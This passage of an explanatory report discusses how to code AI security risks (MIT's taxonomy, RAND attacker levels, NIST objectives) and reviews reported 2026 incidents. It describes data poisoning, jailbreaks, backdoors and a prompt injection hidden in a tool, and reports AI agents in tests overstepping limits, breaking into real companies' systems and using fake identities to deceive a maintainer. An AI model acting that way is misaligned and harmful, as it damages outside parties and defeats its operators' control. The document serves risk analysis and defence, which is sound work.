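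"Other" is the better answer for entity, because a code library is not an AI system making a decision and the sentence mentions nobody else. (The discrepancy could be an error in PromptRiskDB's copy or in the database itself.) The sentence alone doesn't specify intent, which means "other" there too. But elsewhere in the supplement, the team describes toolchain weaknesses as arising unintentionally and cites the paper that the sentence comes from. A coder who had read that paper might well choose "unintentional". Pre-deployment is reasonable because developers use the toolchain while building the model.

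**Leakage of training data.** *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2022) is the source of a risk in the repository called "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information". Suppose it describes a model that has memorised people's names, addresses or medical records and repeats them in its answers. The entity is AI because the model produces the leak. The intent is coded as unintentional because nobody was trying to cause the leak. The timing is post-deployment because the records come out when users ask questions. These are also the most common codes for entity, intent and timing among privacy risks in the repository.

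Small changes to the scenario can change how a risk is coded. If an attacker writes prompts to extract the records, the risk is coded as human and intentional, even if the model's output is the same. If employees paste company secrets into a chatbot, as Samsung employees did when using ChatGPT for help with programming, it is coded as human and unintentional.

| Risk | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
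| Attackers poison a dataset | Human | Intentional | Pre-deployment |
| A user jailbreaks a model | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment |
| The toolchain has a flaw | Other | Other, or unintentional with more context | Pre-deployment |
| A model repeats private training data | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment |

The first and last rows use different rules for timing. A backdoor and a memorised address both enter the model during training and appear when someone uses it, but the backdoor is coded by when it enters and the leak by when it appears. Anyone setting up a coding exercise should decide in advance which moment counts and write it down.

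### When the answer has to be "other"

A coder has to choose "other" in two situations. In the first, the source is clear but more than one answer is right. For example, the poisoning entry covers both biased content and tampering, and developers use energy both in training a model and in running it. In the second, the source doesn't give enough information to choose an answer. For example, the repository item "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift" names a property that a system should have, but doesn't indicate when something might go wrong.

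A defender needs measures in both phases if a risk occurs before and after deployment, but needs to find out more if the timing is unknown. The early drafts of the scheme coded these cases separately, and a team with its own list of risks should do the same by replacing "other" with two codes, "both" and "unknown".

The minimum information needed to code a risk is also unclear. About 8% of the coded risks are marked "other" for entity, intent and timing. These are hard to distinguish from the 136 risks that the team set aside for lack of information.

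Coders can avoid many uses of "other" by first splitting descriptions that combine several risks. "Training data may be biased or poisoned" contains two risks, and each should be coded separately for entity, intent and timing. The MIT team could not rewrite descriptions because it had committed to keeping the sources' wording, but a hospital's security team can.

### Security risks in the domain taxonomy

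Entity, intent and timing make up the repository's causal taxonomy. A second taxonomy sorts the same risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The team adapted it from the list by Weidinger and colleagues. They added subdomain 2.2, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", because attacks on AI systems were among the most common risks that did not fit the original list.

Subdomain 2.2 covers attacks on AI, including weaknesses in toolchains and hardware. Domain 4, "Malicious actors & misuse", covers attacks that use AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. The two kinds of attack can have the same causal code. PromptRiskDB's entry *Security threats* covers AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks and develop weapons, and it is coded as human, intentional and post-deployment. The jailbreak has the same code. Only the subdomain shows whether the model is used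 to carry out the attack or is the target of it.

The name of domain 4 can mislead, because people who poison datasets are malicious actors too. The classification depends on what they attack. The entry about the model that turned harmful after deployment is in 2.2, even though its source lists it under "Malicious Use".

If one event involves both kinds of attack, the coder has to choose, since each risk goes into the single most relevant subdomain. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get malicious code has done something that belongs in 2.2 and something that belongs in domain 4. A developer who wants to know about such cases has to search both, and even that will miss some security risks:

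- Leaks of training data are in 2.1, on privacy, and the team's description of 2.1 includes attackers who extract private records on purpose. Its description of 2.2 also mentions extracting data, so a deliberate theft could be in either. PromptRiskDB's *Misuse tactics to compromise GenAI systems (Data integrity)*, for instance, is in 2.2.
- Inputs that an attacker has altered to make a model fail also come up in 7.3, on lack of robustness.
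- Weaknesses that arise when several agents work together are in 7.6.
- The entry that combines biased content with poisoning is in 1.2, on toxic content.

In the *Patterns* paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the repository's website, reverses the two numbers. Citations should therefore give a subdomain's name as well as its number.

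### Do the domains mix causes with effects?

Gipiškis and colleagues object that MIT's two taxonomies do not cleanly separate cause from effect. The causal taxonomy is supposed to cover causes and the domain taxonomy effects, but some domains are also causes. Their example is domain 7, on AI system safety, failures and limitations, where a system's failure to recognise a pedestrian is the cause of an injury.

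The MIT domain taxonomy mixes hazards with harms, as its security categories show. If an attacker uses a vulnerability to steal medical records, the cause belongs in 2.2 (security vulnerabilities and attacks) and the effect in 2.1 (compromise of privacy), so the coder hesitates between them. Domain 4 is named after a kind of actor, so it largely repeats what the entity and intent fields already record. The MIT team describes the taxonomy in one place as classifying risks by their effects and in another, more accurately, as a catalogue of "hazards and harms".

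This mixture would be a serious fault in a tally of harms, because thefts of data would be spread over several domains depending on how the sources described them. But it helps someone looking for attacks on AI, because subdomain 2.2 contains most of them, whatever damage they do. A pure list of harms would scatter them among privacy, physical injury and financial loss.

A pure list of harms is also hard to write. The one Gipiškis and colleagues propose includes cyberattacks, automated decision-making and autonomous weapons, which are acts or tools that lead to harm rather than harms themselves. They conclude that no way of organising risk sources is obviously best and that a complete list is more important than a tidy one.

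### Finer dimensions

For the causes, Gipiškis and colleagues propose five dimensions, chosen partly because they help people think of countermeasures. Three of them resemble MIT's:

- *Intent* can be intentional, unintentional or partially intentional.
- *Entity* can be human, AI or a combination of the two.
- *Stage of risk emergence* can be before or after deployment.

"Combination" improves on "other". It covers a person who delegates part of a decision to an AI system, and it separates such cases from those where the source names nobody. "Partially intentional" works less well. Gipiškis and colleagues don't define it, and remark only that intent is sometimes hard to establish, which is different from intent being partial. The label would fit a case where an engineer deliberately switches off a slow security filter and doesn't expect the data theft that follows. Under MIT's rule, a coder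 would probably record the theft as unintentional on the engineer's part, and the record wouldn't show that someone chose to remove the protection.

The third dimension, timing, records when a risk *emerges*, which helps coders classify backdoors. They have good reason to code a poisoned model as "before deployment", even if the attacker waits a year to use the trigger. However, the dimension has no option for risks that emerge both before and after deployment.

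The other two dimensions have no counterpart in MIT's code. *Failure dynamics* separates isolated failures, in which the harm matches what went wrong, from system failures, in which parts that each work as intended combine to do damage. The example is the 2010 Flash Crash, when trading programs that were each working properly helped to bring down the US stock market briefly. Most attacks in this field would count as isolated failures, so the dimension does little to distinguish them. It could be useful for agents, where an attacker may combine individually harmless permissions to cause harm.

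*Technical attributes* separates harm caused by what an AI system can do from harm caused by what it does badly. It also separates capabilities inherent in the model from extrinsic ones, which the system gets from tools. This second distinction is the most useful addition for security. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email. A chatbot that can only write text may give a misleading summary, while an agent that can send email may forward the whole inbox. MIT's code is the same for both cases. Marking the agent's capability as extrinsic shows that the tool made the difference, and the owner may be able to restrict that tool without changing the model.

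The division between capability and inadequacy is much less clear. Gipiškis and colleagues admit that a model may write falsehoods because it is good at fiction or because it is bad at facts. A jailbreak is similarly ambiguous because it involves both a failure of the safeguards and a model capable of giving the dangerous answer. The toolchain flaw fits neither category well because the fault is in ordinary software. The dimensions are meant to be exhaustive, but a security team would need to add a value for weaknesses outside the model.

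Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes the idea further. Chin, who also worked on the scheme by Gipiškis and colleagues, uses seven dimensions:

- *intent*
- *competency*, or whether the AI succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted
- *entity*
- *polarity*, or whether one agent is involved or several
- *linearity*, or whether the harm follows a direct path or comes from feedback and cascades
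- *reach*, or whether the harm stays with those directly involved
- *order*, or whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of one

Chin applies the seven dimensions to six catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These two differ only on entity, which is human for the weapons and "variable" for cyberattacks, because AI systems could in theory carry out an attack without human involvement. Some of the answers are hard to accept. For example, Chin marks the reach of the weapons as internal, meaning that the consequences mostly stay with the people directly involved, but most victims of a released pathogen would have had no part in its release.

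Chin's paper has no dimension for timing, which is the more serious gap for attacks on AI. Poisoning a dataset and jailbreaking a model are both intentional human acts, so MIT's much shorter code distinguishes them only by timing. The MIT team added Chin's paper to the repository in December 2025 as a source of risks, but kept its own three questions.

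## Recording who the attacker is

MIT's value "human" covers a teenager who jailbreaks a hospital's chatbot, an engineer who sells the underlying model to a competitor, and a foreign intelligence service that breaks in and copies it. A filter on the chatbot's answers might stop the teenager but wouldn't affect the other two. Limiting which employees can copy the model would hinder the engineer more than the intelligence service.

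A record that helps with choosing defences needs at least three fields. *Position* is where the attacker stands in relation to the system. *Capability* is the skill and money they can put into the attack. *Access and knowledge* covers which parts of the system they can reach and how much they know about it. These vary separately. An employee with little skill may have excellent access, while a highly skilled state attacker may start with none.

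### Position

Six values cover most attacks on general-purpose AI:

- An *outsider* has no account or contract with the organisation that runs the system.
- A *user* has ordinary access to the finished product.
- A *supplier* provides data, software, tools or hardware.
- A *downstream developer* builds a product on someone else's model, and can often retrain it or change its instructions.
- An *insider* works for the organisation that develops or runs the system.
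- A *state* is a government agency or a group working for one.

An attacker's position depends on which organization is keeping the record. If an employee of a toolmaker tampers with the hospital's drug checker, the toolmaker should record the attacker as an insider and the hospital should record them as a supplier. Position also depends on the access the attacker used. The AI workers behind Poison Fountain count as outsiders because they did not use insider access.

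"State" doesn't fit well with the other five values because it describes who is behind an attack rather than the attacker's position. If a government bribes an engineer, for example, both "state" and "insider" apply. The simplest solution is to let coders combine "state" with another value, as in "insider, for a state".

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which covers information systems in general, lists more types of attacker. It separates ordinary insiders from trusted and privileged ones, and divides organisations into competitors, suppliers, partners and customers. The privileged insider category is useful for AI because an employee who can write to the training data poses a very different risk from one who can only use the office chatbot. Downstream developers have no category of their own and would have to go under "customer" or "partner".

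The guide also lists sources of trouble that aren't adversaries, including users and administrators who make mistakes, equipment and software that fail, and disasters such as floods and power cuts. Listing these alongside attackers helps when the cause of an incident is still unclear. An administrator who accidentally overwrites part of a training set may leave much the same traces as a saboteur, so the position field also needs the value "no attacker".

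### RAND's five levels of capability

The research organisation RAND published a scale of attacker capability in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It has five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines each by comparison with a team of a certain size and budget.

| Level | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Starting point | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
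| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider | Up to $1 million, but far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
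| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, and the power to intercept communications | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

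The levels describe operations, and the same attacker can run operations at several levels. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Coding every state as OC5 would therefore overstate the level of most state operations.

OC3 groups insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although RAND acknowledges that the measures only partly overlap. A defender can't tell from "OC3" alone whether to watch the staff or the network, but can if the attacker's position is also recorded.

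Each capacity level has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs against operations of that capacity. RAND's levels are cumulative:

- SL2 consists mostly of doing the basics thoroughly, such as multi-factor authentication and keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems. It doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND regards as one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.
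- SL3 reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, makes them work through software that hinders copying, and requires two independent layers of security.
- SL4 moves critical protections into hardware, for example by physically limiting how fast data can leave, and requires four layers.
- SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except when they are in production use, and requires eight layers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it.

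The definitions are also more tentative at the upper levels, which are best treated as informed guesses. A system at SL3 or SL4 can "likely" thwart the matching operations, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of them. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the last two. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

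RAND's report covers the theft of a model's weights and leaves out data poisoning and most prompt injection. A coder can still use OC1 to OC5 to describe a poisoner's resources, but meeting the matching security level is not evidence that the training data are safe. A laboratory could protect its weights very well and still train on a poisoned comment that a hobbyist posted under a news article.

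### How others have used the levels

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework from weights to the techniques and know-how behind a model. It keeps the five capacity definitions but uses a new set of security levels, because people can carry ideas out of the building in their heads. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. A record of the attackers a company plans for should therefore also name the asset being protected.

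The experts in the study also thought that even an OC1 attacker could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees. Such attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes, so they are weak evidence of the attacker's skill.

Google has adjusted the levels. In September 2025, its safety framework reserved Security Level 4, its highest, for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed in April. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that this version introduced a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. RAND puts both kinds of attacker in OC3, so the new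 level presumably falls between SL2 and SL3. Comparing companies therefore requires checking what each level includes, because the same number may not mean the same protections.

Work has begun on closing the gap RAND described at the top of the scale. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national effort to reach SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including national security leaders and decision-makers at AI laboratories, who are drafting a technical standard for SL5.

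Nevo also warns that AI will strengthen attackers with few resources. RAND's definitions compare an operation with what a team of a given size could do, so one person with a good AI agent could reach OC3 without ten colleagues or a million dollars. A coder who counted only people and money would rate that person too low.

### Capability, intent and targeting

NIST's 2012 guide rates adversaries on three scales instead of one. Each runs from very low to very high, with optional scores from 0 to 100. The capability scale uses phrases such as "sophisticated level of expertise" and "significant resources", which two assessors could easily interpret differently. RAND's categories, which specify teams and budgets, are easier to apply consistently.

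The intent scale measures both an attacker's ambition and their caution. It runs from attackers who want to disrupt or deface something and don't care about being noticed, at the bottom, to those who want to cripple an organisation's core mission from inside its systems, at the top. The scale suits network intrusions, but it isn't obvious where to place someone who spreads a false vaccine claim through a model's training data, because they never need to enter the developer's systems.

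Targeting is the most useful addition. It ranges from attackers with no particular victim to those who persistently study one organisation, its key employees and its suppliers. Suppose a skilled gang publishes a malicious tool and waits to see who connects it. RAND would place the operation in OC2, which includes untargeted work by capable groups. Under NIST's scheme, the gang would rate high on capability and very low on targeting. NIST's description is better for planning because it shows that the gang could do far more if it became interested in the hospital.

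NIST's advice on using these ratings needs care, though. Under the guide, assessors don't expect an attack from adversaries who lack the capability for it, who expect it to fail, or who aren't actively targeting the organisation. The last condition would lead the hospital to dismiss the gang, even though the gang's tool could still reach the hospital's agent through a public registry.

### Access and knowledge

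Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' access using six capabilities in the predictive AI part of NIST's taxonomy. They use "capability" to mean what an attacker controls rather than skill or money, so the word has a different meaning in RAND's scale.

| NIST's term | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change training examples | Data poisoning |
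| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Planting a backdoor directly |
| Testing data control | Alter inputs to the finished model | Adversarial examples |
| Label limit | Change examples but not their labels | Poisoning with correctly labelled pictures |
| Source code control | Change the learning program or the libraries it uses | Tampering with an open-source library |
| Query access | Send inputs and see the answers | Extracting private training data |

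"Label limit" is really a restriction on the attacker, and it seldom matters for a language model's early training because nobody labels the text at that stage. The other five values carry over to language models fairly well. "Control of content the system reads" is worth adding, to cover an attacker who can edit a web page or a tool's description but can't type into the chat. The nearest NIST value is "testing data control", but it doesn't distinguish that attacker from an ordinary user.

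Some attacks require more than one kind of access. A typical backdoor, for example, requires the attacker to control both the training data and a later input. An attacker can also exploit control of the source code, particularly when a company pays someone else to train its model. The record should therefore allow several values for access and distinguish reading from changing. An attacker who can only read the parameters can't plant anything in them, but can use them to design much stronger attacks.

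The attacker's knowledge is recorded as one of three values. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send it queries. A *grey-box* attack is in between. For example, the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case.

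That reasoning is weaker for models that anyone can download. A hobbyist can inspect every parameter of such a model, so detailed knowledge isn't a sign of an insider or a state. That knowledge can also help against closed models, because attackers can design an adversarial input on a model they know fully and then try it on one they can only query.

The fields together separate cases that MIT's code would merge. The capability column gives the least that each attack would take.

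| Attack | Position | Capability | Access | Knowledge of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal publishes a drug checker with a hidden instruction | Supplier | At least OC1 | Content the agent reads | Black-box |
| A patient jailbreaks the hospital's chatbot | User | At least OC1 | Queries | Black-box |
| An engineer at the model's developer plants a backdoor | Insider | OC3, as an insider | Training data, and later queries | Grey-box or white-box |
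| A company retrains a model it has licensed and removes its refusals | Downstream developer | At least OC1 | Model parameters | Grey-box |

### Naming the attackers a defence is meant to stop

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has a safety and security chapter for providers of the most powerful models. A provider that signs it defines a "Security Goal" that specifies the threat actors its security is meant to stop. The goal has to include non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and take account of the current and expected capabilities of the provider's models. The provider then describes the goal to the European Commission's AI Office, lists its security measures and explains how they meet the goal.

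The Code's wording does not name states. A company that expects a foreign intelligence service to target its model has to include that service as an "other expected" actor, but the company itself decides whether to expect one. The Code also counts models that copy themselves out or sabotage their own training among insider threats. A signatory doesn't need a Security Goal for a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

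The Code's third draft may have been stricter. An older template for company safety frameworks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called for security of at least RAND's SL3, and METR (2025) says it based the template on that draft. The final Code sets no RAND level and mentions the RAND report only as an example of guidance a company might follow. This lets companies fit their security to their models but makes their goals harder to compare. For example, two companies could both write "criminal groups" when one means OC2 and the other means OC3.

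Signing the Code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, and that the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026. Writing a Security Goal is still a good exercise for any organisation. A hospital, for example, would find out whether it had considered its own staff as possible attackers.

### Seeing the method but not the person

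A company can choose which attackers to plan for, but after an incident it often can't find out who the attacker was. Investigators see a login, an altered file or a hidden instruction. A login from an engineer's account may mean that the engineer is a thief or that somebody stole the engineer's password. Sophisticated attackers are also hard to detect. RAND reports that most of the advanced groups behind long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years, so known incidents probably under-represent state attackers.

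The method of an attack can establish only a minimum level of capability for the attacker. According to NIST's guide, each kind of attack on its list assumes a certain level of adversary. RAND's experts scored 38 ways of stealing weights and considered eight of them likely infeasible for anyone below OC4, so evidence of one of those eight would point towards a state. A guessed password would not help identify the attacker, because a state can guess passwords too.

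AI companies can see more than most defenders because attackers who use their models type out what they want. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 observed actions to 482 techniques and sub-techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK. This shows how much a company can learn by observing attackers closely. However, these people were attacking *with* AI, so the results don't tell us who poisons or jailbreaks models, or how often.

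Anthropic can learn a good deal about users' behaviour. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Anthropic could also see which of its products people used, and it had Claude grade their technical skill from their prompts and use of tools.

Attackers' skill was a poor predictor of risk. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the score after they removed skill from it to avoid counting it twice, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Lateral movement was the best marker of high risk, with an average score of 56.4 against 46.8 overall, although this may be partly circular because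 the scoring gives such activities a high weight.

The account with the highest possible score belonged to an espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and some low-risk accounts used more. It stood out because its operators had built software around Claude that let the model carry out long stretches of an intrusion by itself, while people made the main decisions. ATT&CK has no identifier for such a setup, so an analyst who had only the list of techniques would probably have ranked GTG-1002 near the middle.

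Even Anthropic could not see everything. Guru and colleagues treat each account as one actor, but a person can open several accounts and a group can share one. They also include only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail, so more careful attackers may be missing. A company may also see someone build working malware but never learn whether they used it. This is one reason Guru and colleagues add the parts of their score instead of multiplying them. With multiplication, an account with no known victim would score zero, however dangerous its malware.

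### When the attacker is unknown

Access is usually the easiest field for an investigator to fill, because logs and altered files show what somebody reached. Capability is harder, and position is often a guess. A sensible rule is to record what the evidence establishes, give capability as a minimum, and enter "unknown" for position, followed by the candidates that nobody has ruled out. If somebody later names a culprit, the record should include who named them, when, and on what evidence.

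"Unknown" should mean that someone looked and couldn't tell. It needs to stay separate from "no attacker" and from "not stated", which is for sources that don't address the question.

Suppose the hospital finds that someone used a nurse's account to add a hidden instruction to a document its agent reads. The entry would be: "Position: unknown (the nurse, or an outsider or state with the nurse's password). Capability: at least OC1. Access: a valid staff account and content the agent reads. Knowledge of the model: unknown." Until the hospital can rule out one of these candidates, it should both reset the password and review what nurses' accounts can edit.

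## Recording intent, including when an AI system acts on its own

The hospital that found a hidden instruction in one of its documents will also want to know why someone put it there. "Intent" in a risk record can mean whether anyone wanted the outcome, as in MIT's intent field, or what the attacker wanted to achieve. A prankster who makes the hospital's chatbot insult patients and a thief who uses it to collect their records both count as "intentional" under MIT's rules. However, limiting which records the chatbot can open would stop only the thief.

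The two meanings of intent need separate fields, because an accident has no attacker and so no aims to record. A single field with values such as "theft", "sabotage" and "accident" also fails when investigators know somebody planted the instruction but can't tell why.

### What the attacker wanted

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues give the attacker four possible objectives.

| Objective | What the attacker is trying to do | Example |
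|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Stop other people from getting useful answers in reasonable time | Poisoned training data that makes a model produce gibberish |
| Integrity violation | Make the system do its job wrongly, in a way that suits the attacker | The comment that teaches a model to favour one maker's vaccines |
| Privacy compromise | Obtain information that the system should protect | The drug checker that collects patients' records |
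| Misuse enablement | Get past the owner's limits on what people may use the system for | A jailbreak that produces instructions the model would normally refuse to give |

These objectives match four of the five headings in NIST's 2025 index. The other, supply chain attacks, describes how an attack reaches a system, so a coder who files an attack under it still has to work out the objective.

The index doesn't list every combination of attack and objective. It omits indirect prompt injection from misuse, presumably because someone who wants to get around a chatbot's restrictions can usually type into it directly. It also omits backdoor poisoning from availability, which is harder to explain, since the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted only produced gibberish. A coder could cite data poisoning under availability, which leaves out the trigger, or backdoor poisoning under integrity,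 which gives the wrong objective. Recording the objective in its own field avoids this problem.

ATLAS records the goal of each step in an attack as a tactic. For the drug checker, the tactics run from Resource Development (the attacker publishes the tool) through Initial Access (the hospital connects it) and Execution (the agent calls it and follows the hidden instruction) to Exfiltration (the record leaves).

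This is most useful when somebody interrupts an attack. If the hospital had found the drug checker before any doctor used it, the evidence would have shown preparation and initial access. "Privacy compromise" would then have been an inference from the tool's description, and the record should mark it as one.

Neither scheme records the motive behind the objective. The codes would be the same whether the criminal wanted to sell the records, blackmail one patient or embarrass the hospital. Motive is best recorded as free text, together with the evidence for it.

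### Whether to separate attacks from accidents

Some taxonomies put deliberate attacks and accidental failures in different categories. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the AI auditing company Eticas, has one category for reliability and another for security and misuse. At its most detailed level, it splits a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merges risks that an auditor would always test together.

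The same rule supports separating attacks from accidents, because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. A quality tester samples ordinary use to estimate how often the system fails, while a threat modeller assumes that somebody is searching for the input that makes it fail. If a chatbot leaks a patient's address once in a million ordinary conversations, the tester may reasonably accept that rate, but an attacker who finds the right wording can cause the leak every time.

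An attack and an accident can both expose the same flaw. If malicious and accidental risks are kept on separate lists, the flaw either appears twice or is missed because each of two teams assumes the other is dealing with it. Separate lists also require whoever fills in the record to know the intent first, which is often the last thing an investigation establishes. For example, a leaked address looks the same in the log whether the user was trying to extract it or worded a question badly.

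Eticas's worked example is a good test of both arguments. The auditor puts someone's email address into the text a model is working with and counts how often the model reveals it to another party. Galdon Clavell and colleagues took their figures for a 2023 version of GPT-4 from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark. The model revealed the address in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a disclosure, 51% with one example and 84% with three. Eticas grades a risk by its worst result, so the model got an E, the bottom grade.

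A quality tester who only asked plainly would have passed this model, so both kinds of testing are necessary. The average of the three results is 45%, which represents neither the ordinary user nor the determined attacker. But Eticas records all three results under a single risk, the leakage of personal information. That also seems right, because keeping addresses out of the model's working text would prevent the leak whatever the user intended.

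It is probably best to give each flaw one entry, with separate results for ordinary and hostile use. Intent then belongs in the incident record, where it can be marked "unknown" without moving the flaw to another list. Teams that want only attacks or only accidents can filter by intent.

Eticas also partly accounts for what people knew, without having to decide whether they were malicious. A model gets the worst severity score if it repeats personal data memorised in training at a rate of 30% or more. For data that a user put into the conversation, the threshold is 60%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that the user in the second case has some awareness of the exposure. They describe these thresholds as a first attempt.

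### When nobody told the system to attack

Under both meanings of intent, an incident is either an attack with a person behind it or not an attack. In 2026, several AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests, although nobody had asked them to attack those systems. "Accident" poorly describes a break-in that an agent worked on for hours, but there was also no attacker using the agent as a tool.

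The term "control incident", as defined by NIST, NSA and CISA, fits such cases and can be applied without determining what the agent wanted. The definition requires that the agent's breach of its operator's limits be "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor any adversary directed it.

According to a footnote, actions resulting from a prompt injection or a planted backdoor count as instructed. So when the drug checker makes the hospital's agent send out a record, that is an attack on the agent, not a control incident, even though nobody at the hospital wanted it. "Uninstructed" is narrower than "unsanctioned", which the companies and testers involved in the 2026 incidents often use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) uses "unsanctioned" for actions beyond the intended scope of a test, which would include actions that an attacker ordered.

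The limits may define the agent's task or keep people in charge of it, and they can be implicit. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation. An event that only created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident is a "near-miss". NIST, NSA and CISA also distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's systems causes both, while one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident.

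### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026, all from "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve secret information. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic reports that none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

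- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.
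- An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into unrelated systems. It stopped after recognising a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

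AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so these agents didn't have to get past a barrier to go online. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, since AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had what it needed.

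### One incident, two sets of codes

Mythos 5's malicious package is a good case for seeing how far two careful coders could differ.

| Question | One coder | Another coder |
|---|---|---|
| MIT entity | AI, because the model chose to publish the package | Other, because the model's choice combined with a human misconfiguration |
| MIT intent | Intentional, because the model meant its code to run on someone else's computer and collect credentials | Unintentional, because the prompt described a simulation and the model did not expect to hit real companies |
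| MIT timing | Pre-deployment, because this was a test before release | Post-deployment, because the model was already acting on the open internet |
| NIST objective | None, because nobody attacked an AI system | Privacy compromise, because the model took credentials and entered a database |
| Control incident | Yes, because real companies were implicitly off limits | No, because the operator told the model to break in and set no limits on where |

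MIT codes a risk as its source presents it, so the entity code depends on which of Anthropic's accounts the coder has read. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which supports "other". AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has. In September, Anthropic attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, which supports "AI". The record should therefore name the account it relies on.

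The disagreement about intent is partly about which outcome to code. The model clearly expected to break into something, but it is much less certain that it expected to break into a real company. Coders can avoid this confusion by writing down the outcome first, for example "code ran on outsiders' computers". The model's use of fake identities in the AISI test is easier to code than the break-in. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes it as dishonesty, and the identities were meant to mislead a reviewer whether or not the model believed the reviewer was a real person.

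"Pre-deployment" is the better answer for timing if deployment means that end users have the product, as the MIT team decided. The timing of the AISI test is harder to classify because AISI notes that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it tested, and it is unclear whether a coder should go by the model or the configuration.

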